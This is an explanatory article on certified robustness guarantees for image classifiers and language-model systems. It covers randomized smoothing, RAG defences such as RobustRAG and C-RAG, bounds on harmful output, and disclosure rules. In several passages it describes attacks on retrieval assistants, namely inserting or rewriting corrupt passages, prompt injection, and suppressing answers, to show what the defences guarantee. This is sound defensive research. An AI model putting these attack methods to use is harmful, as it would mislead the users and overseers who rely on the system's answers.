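Better scores can require more computation. On seven of Kotte's eight datasets, the best score came from generating 10 more answers to each question and counting how many matched the original. This score ranked a good output above a bad one between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Outside one easy task, two scores based on the model's own word probabilities did so only 49% to 62% of the time, where random guessing would get 50%. Generating the extra answers took three to five times as long as generating the original ones.

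### Which tasks Kotte could certify

Kotte's 716 combinations at strict targets cover six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for the average loss among shown outputs. The strongest test certified only 80 of them (11%), mostly in one task. Of those 80, 72 came from the 88 combinations whose losses varied least. Only the dataset for filling in JSON, a structured data format, had losses that varied so little on average.

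| Task | Average base risk | Least that must be withheld for a 10% target | Certified at a 30% target | Certified at a 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in JSON | 3% | 0% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Multiple-choice exams | 42% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| Finding names in text | 46% | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| Answering factual questions | 62% | 58% | 8% | 13% |

The base risks and minimum shares are averages for the five smaller models. A system that withholds 58% of its answers could still show the other 42%, so the minimum share does not fully explain why certification failed at strict targets. Weak confidence scores and small samples must account for much of the rest.

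A better model helps more directly, by lowering the base risk. In one family of models, the average base risk fell from 49% with 3 billion parameters to 36% with 14 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 24% on finding names in news articles. It received a certificate at a 25% risk target, and at 30% it no longer had to withhold anything.

On test data, none of the 80 certificates exceeded its target, and over five random splits of the data only 1 of 409 did. But the paper is a single-author preprint, the JSON tasks came from templates that may be easier than real documents, and some of the tables contain results from an earlier run. The proof of the minimum share does not depend on these experiments.

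One of Kotte's comparisons greatly understates how many answers certification withholds. The certified systems withheld 7.5% of answers on average, while systems using ordinary confidence thresholds withheld about 85% to 87%. But the 7.5% average includes only combinations that earned a certificate, mostly easy ones, while the higher figures cover all the tasks. A fair comparison has to include the cases in which certification failed and the system could show no answers.

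### Why a larger radius costs accuracy

The smoothing radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the lower limit on the winning label's vote share. Raising σ usually lowers p, so more noise can increase or decrease the radius. Suppose p is 99% for an image at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are then 0.58, 0.82 and 0.52, so the middle noise level gives this image the largest radius. A harder image might be misclassified at σ = 0.5 even without an attack.

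Using several votes can also raise accuracy on some images and lower it on others. When a noisy classifier chooses between two labels by majority vote over five independent runs, the majority is right 94% of the time if each run is right 80% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each run is right 40% of the time. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that moving from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on clean images.

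Networks with a known Lipschitz constant L involve a similar trade-off without any noise. For ℓ2 distances, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

> radius = lead of the top score over the runner-up ÷ (L × √2)

With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14. An ordinary network might have a lead of 10, but if the best available limit on L is 10,000, the radius is only 0.0007. Developers therefore restrict the network so that L is at most 1, then train it to produce wide leads. Both steps make it harder for the network to fit the data.

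In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained separate versions of such a network for two radii. The version for a radius of 0.14 correctly classified 57.0% of clean ImageNet images, and the version for a radius of 1 correctly classified 41.0%.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 with a method that trains a classifier on noisy images. Later researchers instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier, usually a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). The classifier then receives a nearly ordinary image, so developers can start from a strong existing model.

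A denoiser sometimes restores the wrong details. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made the denoiser produce especially misleading pictures, then trained the classifier on those pictures. Their denoiser had 552 million parameters and their pretrained classifier had 87 million. Hu and colleagues used a single network with 2 billion parameters and no extra training data.

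| System on ImageNet | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, less noise | 79% | 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1, 56% at 1.5 | 10,100 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, more noise | 68% | 40% at 2, 38% at 2.5, 29% at 3 | 10,100 |
| Hu and colleagues, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 | 1 |

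The drop between radii of 1.5 and 2 comes partly from the number of noise samples. With 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. A radius of 2 therefore requires the higher noise level, σ = 1, which has lower clean accuracy.

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure would run from about 64% to 82%. On ImageNet, they compared their method only with one from 2022, which certified 68% at the same radius, so the comparison does not show that theirs was the best method of 2025. At a radius of 1, however, the gap between 64% and 22.4% is far too large to be sampling error. Smoothing protects many more images here, but its guarantee is statistical and needs about ten thousand times as many runs.

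Hu and colleagues found that extra training data also affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without extra data, enlarging their network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but reduced certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Training the larger network with additional computer-generated images raised its certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%. A network of 512 million parameters trained with the same extra data reached 55.8% certified accuracy and 92.7% clean accuracy.

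Rankings can also change with the radius. Without extra data, the 256-million-parameter network had a certified accuracy of 73.2% at a radius of 0.14, compared with 64.0% for an older design called AOL. At 0.42, AOL led by 49.0% to 43.3%, although its clean accuracy was 71.6%. A paper that reported only one of these radii could make either network look better, depending on which radius it reported.

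### What computation buys

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 noise samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 108 seconds per image. The runs are independent, so 100 processors could finish in roughly a hundredth of the time, but the total amount of computation would be the same. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certification is nearly ten times faster when a calculation on a simplified local model of the network replaces much of the sampling. A proxy test such as ProxC needs fewer runs because it gives up the pointwise guarantee.

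Cullen and colleagues note that methods based on intervals or other exact bounds need time and memory that grow with the network, which can make them impractical for large models. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem when they certify an input, but they restrict which architectures developers can use. Attention, the mechanism at the core of modern language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks. Smoothing works with both kinds of network.

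The staff assistant's vote count requires 10 short runs of the language model, one per passage, while an ordinary assistant might process all the passages in one run. Processing them separately also loses some ability to combine information. If the leave allowance is in one passage and the rules on who qualifies are in another, a single passage may not be enough to answer the question.

### Figures to publish with a guarantee

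A reader needs several figures to judge what a guarantee costs:

| Figure | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without the defence | What the company could have had | 88.6% for a pretrained ImageNet classifier |
| Performance with the defence on clean inputs | The cost when nobody attacks | 79% or 68% for the denoised classifiers |
| Certified performance at several budgets | How quickly protection fades | From 74% at a radius of 0.5 to 29% at 3 |
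| Abstention rate | How often users get no answer | 60% for the staff assistant |
| Average set size | Whether the sets narrow anything down | 59 of 1,000 labels for the improved RSCP+ |
| Computation per input | The running cost and delay | 1 run or 10,100 |

The 88.6% comes from *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* and refers to a larger classifier than the one Hedayatnia and colleagues used, so subtracting 79% from it would not give the exact loss of accuracy from their defence. Papers on certified robustness often use "clean accuracy" to mean the defended system's accuracy on unaltered images. Readers cannot tell from that number alone how much the defence reduced accuracy.

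The figures should also all describe the same system. A table of the best result at each radius can combine results from several noise levels. For example, no single classifier in the ImageNet table has both 79% clean accuracy and 29% certified accuracy at a radius of 3. No attacks succeeded against agents with separate thresholds for each role, but these agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the controller rejected flagged commands, so reporting either figure alone would mislead.

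Accuracy under a strong attack is a useful complement to certified accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) points out, because the gap between them limits how much a better proof could add. If a system has a certified accuracy of 40% and an accuracy under attack of 75%, a better proof might raise the certified accuracy without any change to the system. If its accuracy under attack is only 43%, raising the certified accuracy by much requires a better system.

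For the staff assistant, the abstention rate under attack is as important as the rate on clean passages. The loss counts only wrong answers, so an attacker who suppresses a correct answer causes no loss. Suppose the leading answer has at least 7 votes on 50% of questions, at least 8 on 40%, at least 9 on 28% and all 10 on 14%. Using the vote thresholds from the earlier calibration:

| Corrupt passages in the budget | Votes needed | Withheld on clean passages | Withheld if the attacker aims to suppress answers |
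|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 60% | 72% |
| 2 | 9 | 72% | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 86% | 100% |

With a budget of one passage, the attacker can change one vote for the leading answer, reducing 8 votes to 7, so only answers that start with at least 9 votes are sure to appear. With a budget of two, even a unanimous answer can fall to 8 votes when it needs 9, so the attacker can stop the assistant from answering at all. The 5% guarantee holds in both cases.

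### Who bears the cost

Kotte suggests choosing the target by dividing the cost of a withheld answer by the cost of a wrong one. If a withheld answer costs the company €10 of an employee's working time and a wrong answer costs it €200, the target is 5%. But that ratio is the right cut-off for an individual answer, not for the average risk of the answers shown. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong costs €20 on average, so withholding it for €10 is cheaper. If the average risk is 5%, some answers probably exceed 5%, and the company would save money by withholding those. The best average is therefore usually lower than the ratio.

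The calculation also adds together harms to different people. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 questions come from warehouse staff, whose short, misspelled questions tend to split the vote. The assistant answers 20 of these and 380 of the other 800. If 2 of the 20 answers and 48 of the 380 are wrong, the error rate over all questions, answered or not, is 1% for warehouse staff and 6% for everyone else. By that measure, warehouse staff have the safer service, although the assistant answers only 10% of their questions.

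The company would notice this if it published the share of questions answered for each group. It could also calibrate a separate threshold for warehouse questions. Raising the permitted error rate on those questions from 1% to 5% would let the assistant answer more of them, while questions from other staff would need a stricter threshold to bring their error rate down from 6%. The company would have to choose how to divide errors and unanswered questions between the two groups, because an overall 5% target does not determine this.

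If the company sends withheld questions to human reviewers who spend 5 minutes on each, the 600 withheld out of every 1,000 take 50 hours. The assistant's guarantee doesn't cover the reviewers' mistakes. If they are wrong on 3% of those questions, they add 18 wrong answers to the 50 that the guarantee permits, for a total error rate of up to 6.8%. The company should measure the reviewers' error rate on withheld questions, because these are likely to be harder than average and reviewers may read the same corrupt passage.

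An attacker could also add to the reviewers' work. In the vote example, corrupting one passage per question could raise the number of withheld answers from 600 to 720, which adds 10 hours of review. If the reviewers could not keep up, employees would wait longer, and managers might want to lower the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 7 votes, the assistant would answer more questions, but its guarantee against one corrupt passage would no longer hold.

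## Published guarantees restated in full

Leaving out almost any part of a guarantee makes it look better than it is. The table below lists a question about each part for whoever publishes the guarantee.

| Part | Question to ask | What goes wrong without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which versions of which components does the proof cover? | Readers apply the proof to a product that has since changed |
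| Unit | Is the claim about one input, an average input, a group or a conversation? | Readers take an average for a promise about every answer |
| Loss | What counts as a failure, and who or what decides? | A stable wrong answer, or a failure the judge missed, counts as a success |
| Assumptions | Which population and dates do the calibration data come from? | Companies rely on the bound for questions it never covered |
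| Corruption budget | What can the attacker change, by how much, at what stage and knowing what? | A practical attack falls outside the proof |
| Bound | How large can the loss be, and what is it a share of? | Readers take 5% of all questions for 5% of the answers shown |
| Probability | Which random draws does it refer to, and does the attacker act before or after them? | Readers take a 95% confidence level for 95% correct answers |
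| Components outside the proof | Which parts rest on tests or assumptions? | A faulty parser breaks a system that looks certified |
| Cost | How many answers, how much accuracy and how much computation does the guarantee use up? | A system that never answers looks like the safest one |
| Expiry | Which changes end the guarantee? | An old figure stays in the brochure |

Papers usually spread the details of a guarantee over a theorem, an experimental setup and a table of results. The next three examples, all for language models, bring these details together.

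### Counting keywords in RobustRAG

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG is a defence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. The model responds to each passage separately by default, or to small groups of passages if developers choose, and the system then combines the responses.

For multiple-choice questions, the system counts votes. In the main experiments, the attacker inserts one passage into the top 10, which pushes out the lowest-ranked passage and leaves the other nine clean. If one answer leads by at least two votes among those nine, the inserted passage can't change the result.

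This corruption budget is narrower than the staff assistant's because it only lets the attacker insert a passage. An attacker who can rewrite any of the 10 passages can also remove the best evidence, so a certificate against that attacker has to hold whichever passage is lost. Xiang and colleagues explain how to adapt their method to this stronger attacker, but their main results are for insertion.

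Simple voting fails for free text, because "25 days" and "New staff get 25 days" are different strings. RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each response, counts each keyword at most once per response and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without the passages. With the default settings and 10 passages, a keyword survives if it appears in at least a fifth of the responses, excluding "I don't know" responses.

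In the question about leave for new staff, if eight of the nine clean passages lead to an answer, one leads to "I don't know", and the attacker's passage also leads to an answer, there are nine answers. A fifth of nine is 1.8, so a keyword needs to appear in at least two of them.

| Keyword | Clean responses that contain it | Most the attacker can make it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 6 | 7 | Always survives |
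| 20 days | 1 | 2 | Attacker decides |
| Unpaid leave | 1 | 2 | Attacker decides |
| 40 days | 0 | 1 | Never survives |

The attacker controls two keywords, so there are four possible sets of survivors: "25 days" alone, with "20 days", with "unpaid leave", or with both. The system sorts keywords alphabetically, so the attacker can't choose their order. To certify the question, the procedure runs the model on all four sets and checks each answer. If the model answered "20 days" when given both figures, the question would get no certificate, even though the clean responses favoured 25 days by six to one. Every further keyword that the attacker controls doubles the number of sets, and the procedure gives up when there are more than 15.

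The printed procedure considers only keywords from clean responses, so it would overlook one the attacker invents. Suppose only four clean passages lead to an answer. The attacker's passage makes five, and a keyword needs to appear in only a fifth of them, or one, to survive, so any keyword the attacker invents will survive. At these settings, developers who follow the procedure should refuse to certify any question with fewer than five clean answers.

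Another version of RobustRAG combines the passages while the model generates its answer. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when given each passage separately. One passage can change a token's total by at most 1. If the nine clean passages give "25" a total of 6.2 and "20" a total of 1.9, the lead is 4.3, so a single corrupt passage can't reverse it.

The next table shows accuracy on 100 questions from each dataset. The multiple-choice and short-answer questions from RealtimeQA are about recent news, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google. The passages came from Google Search.

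| Dataset | Combined by | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, defended | Llama 2, certified | Mistral, defended | Mistral, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Votes | 79% | 78% | 69% | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Token totals | 61% | 61% | 31% | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% | 61% | 26% |
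| Natural Questions | Token totals | 57% | 53% | 36% | 62% | 29% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean passages only slightly, and both 7-billion-parameter models do far better with defended retrieval than with no retrieval. Llama 2 without retrieval answers only 2% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions correctly. The certified figures for short answers are much lower than those for multiple choice because an attacker can interfere with free text in more ways.

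For the two short-answer datasets, a response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. "Either 20 or 25 days" would therefore pass, although it wouldn't help the employee much.

With 100 questions, the sampling error is also large. For Mistral's 38%, the 95% confidence interval for similar questions is about 28% to 48%. The procedure also needs clean passages and the right answer, so developers can certify test questions but not a question an employee has just asked. The staff assistant avoids this limitation by using certified losses for calibration.

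A prompt injection attack reduced undefended Llama 2's accuracy on short RealtimeQA questions to 1%. With keyword counting, accuracy under the same attack was 64%. The worst-case accuracy with keyword counting on those questions therefore lies between 34%, the certified accuracy, and 64%.

Xiang and colleagues also had the models write short biographies, which a language model graded from 0 to 100 against a reference. In this task the attacker can sometimes choose between two next tokens, so the number of possible texts grows quickly. When there were more than about 1,000, the team sometimes graded a random 100 and reported the lowest grade, marking the result as approximate. The lowest grade in a sample is equal to or higher than the lowest among all possible texts, so the reported figure isn't a certified bound.

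RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. The increase stayed below 10 times because the model reads only one passage per run. With token totals, Mistral lost 7 points of clean accuracy. Reading passages in groups of three removed that loss but reduced certified accuracy, since one corrupt passage can then spoil one of only four groups.

### Later defences against corrupt passages

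Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object to RobustRAG's strong assumptions that each useful passage is enough to answer the question by itself, that the search component finds plenty of these passages, and that the company can afford several model runs per question. Their two methods instead try to keep malicious documents out of the top results. RAGPart splits documents into fragments and averages their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), which dilutes any fragment that an attacker wrote to attract searches. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document and looks for any whose removal makes the document much less similar to the question.

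Both defences reduced successful attacks in tests, but neither has a certificate. Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the usual proof for such voting schemes does not apply when the system returns several top documents instead of one. The staff assistant could still use these defences to make its assumed limit of one corrupt passage more plausible.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do prove a guarantee, but about a different quantity. Their system takes every subset of a given size from the retrieved passages and represents each as a point. It then finds the smallest ball containing more than half of the points, and gives the language model a weighted average of the passages at its centre.

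The method relies on most subsets being clean. Ten passages form 120 subsets of three. One corrupt passage leaves 84 of these (70%) clean, but two leave only 56 (47%). Subsets of two tolerate two corrupt passages better, because 28 of the 45 (62%) are still clean.

Let R be a radius large enough for the ball to hold a majority even after the worst permitted corruption. Tan and colleagues prove that an attack can move the centre by at most 2R, or 3R with the faster approximation they use in practice. They measure distance as an angle, which can't exceed 180 degrees, so the 3R bound rules nothing out once R reaches 60 degrees. The theorem doesn't connect the movement of the centre to the text that the model writes, so even a small bound doesn't show that the answer stays the same or is correct.

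PRA-RAG's best-known results are therefore measurements. On MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, its accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate was 1% when 20% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. The attackers knew how the search component worked but not the language model's weights, and the defence mainly targets false information, not hidden instructions. RobustRAG allows for an attacker who knows everything and can write anything. PRA-RAG's 71% isn't directly comparable with RobustRAG's 38%, because the first is an average under certain attacks and the second is proved for all attacks in the budget.

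### C-RAG and changes in the population

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, give an upper bound on the average loss of a retrieval system, without considering attackers. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on four writing tasks, including writing email subject lines and sentences that describe data. The system searched more than 6 million documents for worked examples for the model to imitate.

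C-RAG's loss is 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 for how many words a text shares with a reference in the same order. This can work reasonably well for describing data but would be a poor choice for the staff assistant. If the reference is "new staff get 25 days", the wrong answer "new staff get 20 days" shares four of five words and has a loss of only 0.2, while the correct answer "25 days for recent hires" has a loss of 0.6. C-RAG can also generate several texts and count only the best one. The bound then doesn't apply to a user who sees just one of them.

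To get the bound, Kang and colleagues measure the average loss R̂ on n calibration examples and add a margin for sampling error. They take the lower of two standard limits, one of which is the value b above R̂ that solves

> R̂ × ln(R̂/b) + (1 − R̂) × ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ) ÷ n

They set δ to 10%. With an average loss of 30% on 1,000 examples, the bound would be about 33%.

The calculation supports a bound on the average loss, with 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. The proposition in the paper is worded as if the loss on a single new example stays below the bound with 90% probability, which doesn't follow. If the loss is 1 on 30% of examples and 0 on the rest, the average is 30% and the bound is about 33%, but 30% of new examples exceed it. The bound applies to one choice of settings, such as the number of retrieved examples. For a search over many settings, C-RAG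 has a separate procedure that divides δ among them.

C-RAG also allows the population to change by a limited amount, which Kang and colleagues measure with the Hellinger distance. For two populations that give each possible input the probabilities p and q,

> Hellinger distance = √(1 − sum of √(p × q))

The distance is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. When payroll questions rise from 20% to 50% of all questions and nothing else changes, the sum is √(0.2 × 0.5) + √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.949, so the distance is about 0.23.

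Let ρ be the largest distance allowed and s the standard deviation of the calibration losses. Before adding margins for sampling error, the new limit is

> R̂ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R̂) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × s

For R̂ = 30%, s = 20 percentage points and ρ = 0.2, this comes to 30% + 5.5% + 10.8%, or about 46%. The sampling margins for 1,000 examples and δ = 10% raise it to about 64%.

In their tests, Kang and colleagues found that the bound rose steadily with the distance and stayed informative up to 0.2, which only means that it was below the largest possible loss. A bound that goes from 33% to 64% meets this low standard but may be of little use to a company. The payroll example, at 0.23, is outside the range in which the bound stayed informative.

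The simpler rule from the discussion of calibration, which adds the total variation distance, can even give a lower limit than C-RAG's formula. A Hellinger distance of 0.2 permits a total variation distance of up to 0.28, so the simpler rule gives a limit of about 33% + 28% = 61%. With more data, C-RAG's formula gives the lower limit. With 10,000 examples, it gives about 52%, compared with 59% for the simpler rule.

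The researchers knew the distance because they created the shifts in their tests by reweighting the data, but a company rarely knows it. The formula also can't replace a corruption budget. If every attacked input contains a phrase that never occurs in the calibration data, the two populations don't overlap and the distance is 1, even if the attacker changed only one passage.

Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval is likely to lower the bound. The proof uses a simplified one-layer model in which each example is a single token. In their tests on the full model, retrieving more examples did lower the bound.

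### Harmful output from a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the chance that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The only randomness in the claim comes from the model's sampling, which can produce a harmful response even after 1,000 refusals.

A judge decides which responses are harmful. The method accepts any judge, including a person, as long as a harmful response stays harmful however it continues. In three of the four experiments, the judge counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The loss in those experiments therefore tracks mentions of the listed terms more closely than harm, because the judge flags a refusal that names a listed item and misses a dangerous answer that uses other words.

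Repeated sampling gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. If n responses are all harmless, the upper limit of the usual two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Nazeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 generated tokens for each setting, which is enough for at most a few dozen responses in three of the experiments.

Their new method instead produces a lower bound on the probability of harm. It treats all possible responses as a tree, in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. Suppose the model starts its response with a certain token 1% of the time, and a listed term follows that token 2% of the time. This path contributes 0.02% to the probability of harm. If the search finds another path that adds 0.01%, the total is at least 0.03%, because unexplored paths can only increase it.

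The method compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then favours branches that resemble the harmful ones when searching. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the search finds less, but the lower bound still holds. The word "sound" in the title refers to this lower bound, which has no failure probability. The upper bounds can be wrong if the sample is unlucky.

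| Request in the prompt | Model | Upper bounds (95% interval) | Responses behind them | Highest sound lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substance, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 24.7% to 28.4% | 11 to 13 | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Dangerous substance, for an attack | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.8% to 5.2% | About 70 to 95 | 6 in 10 million |
| Software for breaking into a network | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% to 9.4% | About 38 | 4 in 100 million |
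| Advice on a robbery | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% to 11.9% | About 30 to 41 | 1.3 in a million |

The ranges cover different sampling settings, and the numbers of responses follow from the upper bounds. At the setting with the highest lower bound, the experiment establishes only that the probability of harm is between 0.000134% and 10%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,700 responses, none of them harmful.

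A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but can't certify that it is safe. The bound is useful for finding rare failures, and it matters when people can try repeatedly. If the bound is 1.34 in a million, someone who submits the prompt a million times has at least a 74% chance of getting a harmful response. The bounds don't cover a reworded prompt, and Nazeri and colleagues leave populations of prompts to future work.

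### The three guarantees side by side

Applying the checklist to one result from each paper gives the following statements:

| Part | Xiang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Mistral 7B with keyword counting, always choosing the likeliest token | Llama 2 7B with fixed retrieval settings | Llama 3.2 3B with fixed sampling settings |
| Unit | Each of 100 test questions | Average input from a population | One prompt |
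| Loss | 1 if the response lacks the reference answer | 1 − ROUGE-L | 1 if the judge finds the response harmful |
| Assumptions | The nine remaining passages are clean | Calibration data match use, or differ by at most ρ | Harmful responses stay harmful as they continue |
| Corruption budget | Any text in one inserted passage | No attacker | No attacker |
| Bound | Loss of 0 on 38 questions | Calibration average plus margins | Between 0.000134% and 10% |
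| Probability | Certain for the test questions, unstated for new ones | 90% over calibration sets | Lower bound certain, upper bound from a 95% interval over responses |
| Outside the proof | Search component, rounding | Search component, estimate of ρ | Judge's accuracy |
| Cost | Up to 3.7 times the running time | Larger collections slow the search | About an hour per experiment on one H100 chip |
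| Expiry | Unstated | Unstated for changes to the model | Unstated |

Only the first column describes robustness to an attacker. All three papers use some form of the word "certify", so a buyer searching for certified language models could easily treat them as competing products.

### The staff assistant's full statement

The assistant's guarantee can now include everything that the brochure left out. Suppose the company drew its 999 calibration questions at random from those that staff asked between January and March 2026, and that the personnel department supplied the right answers. With one vote per passage and a budget of one corrupt passage, calibration on worst-case losses set the threshold at 8 votes. The technical statement is:

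> The system is version 1 of the assistant, with fixed weights, prompt, tokenizer, decoding settings, parser, retriever, software and hardware. It uses 10 model runs per question, one for each retrieved passage, and shows the leading answer if that answer has at least 8 votes. The next question, with its clean passages and right answer, is exchangeable with n = 999 questions from January to March 2026, which the personnel department labelled. The loss is 1 if some replacement of the text of at most k = 1 passage would make the assistant show a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know the whole system but does not choose the questions or alter the calibration records. The expected loss is at most α = 5%, averaged over the calibration set, the next question and the model's own sampling, with no separate δ. This does not bound the risk for any particular question, topic, group or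 conversation. The code has passed tests but has not been proved correct, and the limit of one corrupt passage is an assumption. The assistant withholds 60% of answers on clean passages, so on average at most 12.5% of the answers it shows without an attack are wrong. Under attack it withholds up to 72%, which raises that limit to 18%. Any change to the system, the company's rules or the population of questions ends the guarantee until the developers recalibrate.

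The 18% is 5% divided by 28%, the share of questions the assistant still answers if an attacker suppresses as many answers as possible.

For employees, the same statement might read:

> On average, at most 5 questions in 100 will get a wrong answer on screen, judged by the personnel department's answers, even if someone who knows exactly how the assistant works has rewritten one of the 10 passages it reads. This is an average over many questions and possible test sets, so it does not guarantee a result for any one question, topic, person or conversation. It holds only if staff keep asking the kinds of questions they asked between January and March 2026, our software works as it did in tests, no attacker chooses the questions or tampers with our test records, at most one passage is corrupt, and we test again after any change to the assistant, its computers or company rules. To stay within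 this limit, the assistant runs its language model 10 times per question and declines to answer about 60 questions in 100, or up to 72 if someone is trying to block answers. Because the limit counts declined questions too, on average as many as 1 in 8 of the answers you see may be wrong, or nearly 1 in 5 during an attack.

The phrase "the kinds of questions" is used here to mean exchangeability, which is a stricter condition than the phrase suggests. A new payroll system could make familiar-looking questions much harder, so the company should link the employee version to the technical one.

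### What disclosure rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this information for high-risk systems, a category that covers many uses in employment, policing and the courts. It would probably include an assistant that helps decide whom to promote, but not one that only explains leave rules.

Article 13 requires instructions that give the system's purpose, the accuracy, robustness and security that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe the computing resources the system needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and security throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, providers must address threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

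The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The two articles cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and part of the cost. But they don't require providers to state a corruption budget with its units, or to say whether a figure is an average, a confidence limit or a test result. A provider could declare 95% accuracy and leave most of the checklist unanswered.

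Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that none of the main regulatory frameworks defines acceptable risk as a number. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then check whether a system meets that limit. They write the acceptable rate as δ, which corresponds to the target risk α here, not to the certificate's failure probability. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion working hours.

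The proposed test, RoMA, needs no access to a model's internals. It makes random changes of limited size to an input and each time records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong label. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that a score exceeds a set threshold. An extended version averages the results over many inputs in one category.

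This certificate would state several items on the checklist, including the unit, the bound and the size of the changes. Levy and Perl make clear that it doesn't cover attackers. Random changes can easily miss the rare ones an attacker would look for.

The fitted curve is another weak point. Directly showing a rate of one failure per billion hours, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. RoMA needs far fewer samples because it extrapolates from ordinary scores to extreme ones, where an error in the curve's shape matters most. Its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft-control networks, but that doesn't establish its accuracy for rates near one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, for example when a language model receives text with random typing errors.

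Privacy engineers already have a closer equivalent of the checklist in Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2025. Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can affect a published result. In its basic form, adding or removing a unit changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

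The guidelines advise checking what that unit is before comparing values of ε. Suppose a shop protects each purchase with ε = 0.1, which allows probabilities to change by about 11%. For a customer with 50 purchases, the limits add up to ε = 5, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 148. The guidelines also cover the people who handle the raw data, the security of the system and the way it collects data, because a failure in any of these can expose information that the mathematics was supposed to protect.
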